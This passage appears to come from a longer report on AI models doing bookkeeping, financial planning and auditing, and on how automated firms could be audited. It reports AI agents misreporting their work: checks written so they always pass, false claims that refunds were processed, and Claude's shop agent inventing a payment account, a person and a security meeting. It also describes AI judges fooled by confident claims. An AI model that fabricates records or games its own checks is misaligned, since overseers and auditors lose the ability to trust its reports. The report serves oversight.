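| Tasks fully correct in at least one of eight attempts | 21.5% | Muse Spark 1.1 |
| Tasks fully correct in all eight attempts | 2.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol |

One sample task shows how two accounting records can match and both be wrong. A law firm had paid outside lawyers $23,500 to work on a client's case. Under its own rules, the firm should have recorded the payment as an advance to the client, which is an asset, but it recorded an expense. The model compared the list of client advances with the general ledger and reported that they matched, but each showed zero advances because the $23,500 had been left out. The model had not opened the document that set out the rule.

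Most of the failures that Benchek and colleagues examined came from poor reasoning rather than failing to find or open files. In one case, Claude Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. Models from different companies sometimes made the same mistake. For example, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both reported the floor area of one new lease as the total for the whole business. A firm that used one of these models to check the other would not have caught that error.

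These scores understate how well AI handles ordinary bookkeeping, because the designers kept tasks on which three earlier models had done badly. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, reports that Mercor gave simplified versions of the tasks to 12 licensed accountants with an average of five and a half years' experience. Their average score was about 37 percent. Claude Opus 5 scored 100 percent in all 20 attempts and finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the accountants' attempts took between half an hour and three hours.

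The comparison put the accountants at a disadvantage because they had no colleagues to ask, did not know the companies, and could have a score ruined by one overlooked number. The task writers had expected junior accountants to score only about 30 percent. Still, the result suggests that an automated firm's books could contain fewer mistakes than books kept by people when the work is well defined.

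By November the top score on the harder test had risen to 71.5 percent, according to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting*. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* shows that Google's Gemini 4 Argon achieved this score, with Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 about a point behind. Mercor had cut the test from 160 tasks to 100 by then, so better models may not explain all of the rise. The best models still fully completed only a small share of tasks on the first attempt.

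Cheap models can already keep small, tidy sets of books. In *GLM 5.2 is (nearly) as accurate as a human book-keeper*, Kurkiewicz (2026) used a publicly downloadable model to prepare a quarterly VAT return for his own company, Vineyard Finance. The model processed 59 transactions in 68 minutes for $2.73, and its figure for the tax due was within 7 pence of the one people had calculated. The people also had to find the invoices and work out what unclear payments were for, while the model was given this information. Vineyard Finance publishes a blog for its bookkeeping software, so it had an interest in the result.

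### Wrong documents and checks that always pass

Auditors need the documents behind a figure as much as the figure itself. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on bundles of invoices, contracts and bank statements from imaginary businesses. The models had to write the ledger entries, cite the documents behind each one and produce a balance sheet. The best model got the balance sheet exactly right 46 percent of the time.

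In a smaller set of 143 cases, Gemini 3 Flash cited the wrong documents for 52 percent of the entries for which it had given the right accounts and amount. Telling it to cite more carefully barely helped. Gemini 3 Flash was not one of the strongest models even then, so the rate is probably lower for the best systems now. But an auditor who followed a wrong citation would find a document that did not support the entry, and might waste hours or suspect fraud where there was none.

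Tumpati and colleagues also told models where their balance sheets did not match their own entries. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points across three model families, but smaller models became worse at noticing contradictions between the source documents. Pressure to make the totals agree may have led them to overlook these contradictions.

Models also keep running totals poorly when they have to rely on their own notes. In *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents*, Shutova, Olenina and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents long message histories that mixed transactions with irrelevant chat, then asked who owed what to whom. On the longest of these tasks, the best system scored 0.16 out of 1 and the others scored zero. A firm can avoid such errors by having its agents use ordinary accounting software, which adds correctly however many entries there are.

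Financial planning is harder to check than bookkeeping because a forecast can't be compared with a bank statement. *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 agents on MBABench-2.0, a set of 101 tasks that each involve building a financial spreadsheet from scratch. An agent passed a task if its answers were all correct and it broke few of the 128 other criteria, many of which concern how easily someone else can follow and reuse the spreadsheet. The best agent passed 16 percent of tasks.

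Among the 12 agents that used Claude or GPT models, misread instructions and poor professional judgement caused 85 percent of the wrong results. One agent paid staff a full month's salary twice a month. Others compared a profit that included miscellaneous income with a budget that left it out. Weaker agents more often made errors in building the spreadsheet, such as broken formulas. An auditor can find a broken formula by recalculating it, but a salary paid twice still adds up correctly, so the auditor has to know the employment contract to catch the error.

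Many agents also wrote checks that could not fail. The top-ranked agent set a forecast to the average of the past five years, then checked that it lay between the lowest and highest of those years, which is always true of an average. In dozens of workbooks, the main error indicator could show "OK" while some of the checks behind it were broken. An auditor who relied on a firm's own automated checks would have to test whether each one can report a problem, for instance by entering a deliberate error.

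### A shop run by Claude

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the company and Andon Labs, which evaluates AI safety, put Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The model, which they called Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers by text message. The shop lost money, partly because employees talked Claudius into selling tungsten cubes far too cheaply.

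Some of what Claudius reported was false. For a time it told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. It described a conversation about restocking with a nonexistent person at Andon Labs. After claiming to be a human who would deliver orders in a blazer, it recorded in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place.

A bank reconciliation would have exposed the invented account, because the money would never have arrived. An auditor would have found the invented meeting much harder to detect, because it left no trace outside the shop's own notes. Anthropic knew the meeting was invented only because the supposed participants could say it never happened.

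In a second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius newer models and better tools, including software for tracking customers, and opened shops in New York and London. Weeks with a loss largely disappeared. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* notes that legal mistakes and manipulation by customers were still problems.

In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal described a similar trial in its newsroom. Reporters gave the AI shopkeeper forged board minutes suspending its AI chief executive's authority. The shopkeeper accepted them and gave away its inventory, and the business ended up more than $1,000 in debt. Its records might have accurately described what it did and still relied on a false document, so an auditor would have had to ask the real directors whether they had met.

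The trials involved tiny businesses using older models, and staff were trying to trick the models for fun, so the results are poor evidence of how often a current system would record something that never happened. But they show that an AI system can make a false entry without planning to defraud anyone, so an auditor cannot rule out false entries by showing that nobody had a motive.

### AI systems as auditors

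A program can examine all one million entries in a ledger instead of a sample of 300. Auditors have for years used simple rules to do this, such as flagging entries made at weekends or for round amounts, but the rules produce far too many false alarms. *AuditCopilot* (Kadir, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on artificial ledgers and on real ones with the names removed. The models found suspicious entries more accurately than the rules or older machine-learning methods, and produced written explanations of their choices.

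AI can also find errors that a comparison of totals would miss. *MBABench* (Yen, Poeltl and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI judge that detected that an agent had added up the wrong four quarters in a spreadsheet, even though the quarterly figures were so similar that the answer came out right. In another case, the judge detected that an agent had pasted in more than 1,000 rows of results calculated elsewhere, leaving no formulas for a reviewer to follow.

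When false entries are rare, even a good detector leaves people a lot of work. Suppose a firm records a million entries a day, 100 of them false, and a program catches 90 of those but also flags 1 percent of the genuine entries. It would produce 10,089 flags a day, fewer than one in a hundred of them correct. At ten minutes per flag, checking them would take about 210 full-time workers. The firm or its auditor would need a far lower rate of false alarms or a second program to sort the flags.

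Detecting fraud by senior managers is harder than finding odd entries, because managers also control the explanations. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) tested current models on real company filings that later led to SEC enforcement. The models struggled to combine the figures, the managers' account of them and the evidence from later corrections. *AuditBench* (2025) found that models could spot errors in financial statements but had trouble explaining them, citing the relevant accounting standard or completing a full audit.

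An AI auditor may also accept another AI system's false claim that it has finished a job. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 simulated customer-service cases handled by agents from eight model families. The agents failed in 1,730 cases, and in 36 percent of those failures the agent claimed success in its last message. One airline agent reported that it had processed a $686 refund, but the database contained no refund.

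Advani then asked five other AI models to separate these false successes from real ones. The best scored 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models did no better when Advani gave them the full requirements of the task. They tended to treat confident closing statements as evidence that the agent had done the work.

A much simpler program, trained on the wording of past cases, scored 0.83. If people reviewed the tenth of cases that this program rated most suspicious, they would find 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent if they relied on the best AI judge. But half of the cases the simpler program flagged would be false alarms, and it worked less well in a type of business missing from its training cases.

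The five judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may be harder to mislead. An AI auditor is probably more reliable when it tests records for specific faults than when it reads a transcript and judges whether the work went well. Poeltl and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to check finished spreadsheets against a fixed list of criteria. It agreed with human experts in 96.4 percent of 1,152 verdicts, although it missed about 11 percent of the faults.

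For auditors, the most useful result is that false claims made up 45 percent of failures in the airline cases and 48 percent in the retail ones, but only 3 percent in the telephone-company cases, where the simulated customer could see whether the service worked. Advani cautions that the telephone-company cases were only one setting, with 15 false successes, and that they also differed from the others in further ways. Still, an auditor would expect this pattern, because a customer who can check a claim does much the same job as one who answers a confirmation letter.

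### What audit regulators have found

Regulators have so far looked mainly at auditors' own use of AI. In June 2025 Britain's Financial Reporting Council published a review of how the six largest audit firms approve new software, including AI tools. The firms tested tools before letting staff use them, but did not formally measure how the tools affected audit quality. Without that measurement, a firm cannot tell whether a program that examines every entry finds more errors than its staff did by checking a sample.

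The council published guidance at the same time, with the example of a tool that picks out high-risk ledger entries. This is a fairly cautious use of AI, because an auditor still investigates each selected entry and decides what it means.

In 2024, staff of the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) asked audit firms about generative AI. The firms said they used it mostly for administration and research, and that people remained responsible for the work. Some companies had begun to use it to prepare their accounts, for example in simple reconciliations.

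New PCAOB rules on analysis by software cover financial years that begin on or after 15 December 2025. For most companies, auditors will first apply them to the 2026 accounts and finish those audits in early 2027. When an auditor gets outside information, such as bank data, electronically through the client, the rules require the auditor to consider whether the client could have changed it. Such changes are one of the main risks in auditing an automated firm.

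### Complete logs or too much to review

In some ways, automated firms should be easier to audit than ordinary ones, because their software can record every action with its time and supporting document. *AccountAgent* describes a system meant to let an auditor trace any figure in a report to its origin. Ordinary software does the arithmetic so that the language model cannot make up the results. At First Brands, by comparison, the company's own lawyers did not know what customers had paid.

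The counterargument is that the logs would be too long, the systems would change too often, and machine-written explanations would sound right even when they were wrong. Length is the least serious objection. Software can search a million entries, and already searches far more share orders than that, although people must still investigate what it flags.

Constant change is a more serious problem because of how auditors test controls. If a conventional program blocks every payment above $10,000 that lacks approval, an auditor can test it once and rely on it until someone changes the code. An AI system may give different answers to the same question. In Benchek and colleagues' July results, the best models solved far more tasks at least once than they solved every time.

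An auditor would have to test an AI control many times. If the control passed 300 random tests without a failure, the auditor could be about 95 percent confident that it failed less than 1 percent of the time. A firm that replaced the model every month would need a new set of tests each month. A year-end audit would have to cover all twelve versions, which would be possible only if the firm had kept them.

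An AI system's explanations of its entries are the hardest audit evidence to rely on. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), an AI agent manages a simulated company's finances. Its conversation history resets every month, and it can carry information forward only in a notepad. If an auditor asked such a system in March why it had made an entry in January, it would have to work out the reason from its notes, and its answer could be fluent but wrong. Human managers also forget and invent reasons, but an auditor can question several of them separately and compare their answers. Comparing answers from several copies of one model would be less useful, because the copies would be more likely to make the same mistake.

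Complete logs would therefore make it easier to find out what an automated firm's software did, but not whether the transactions were real. To check that, the auditor needs counterparties that keep their own records and have no reason to lie. A firm that sells to the public and uses an ordinary bank has many such counterparties, and could well be easier to audit than a similar firm today. The automated companies in Critch's story would mostly trade with one another. If they all rented the same AI model, that model could write both a company's ledger entry and the counterparty's letter confirming it.
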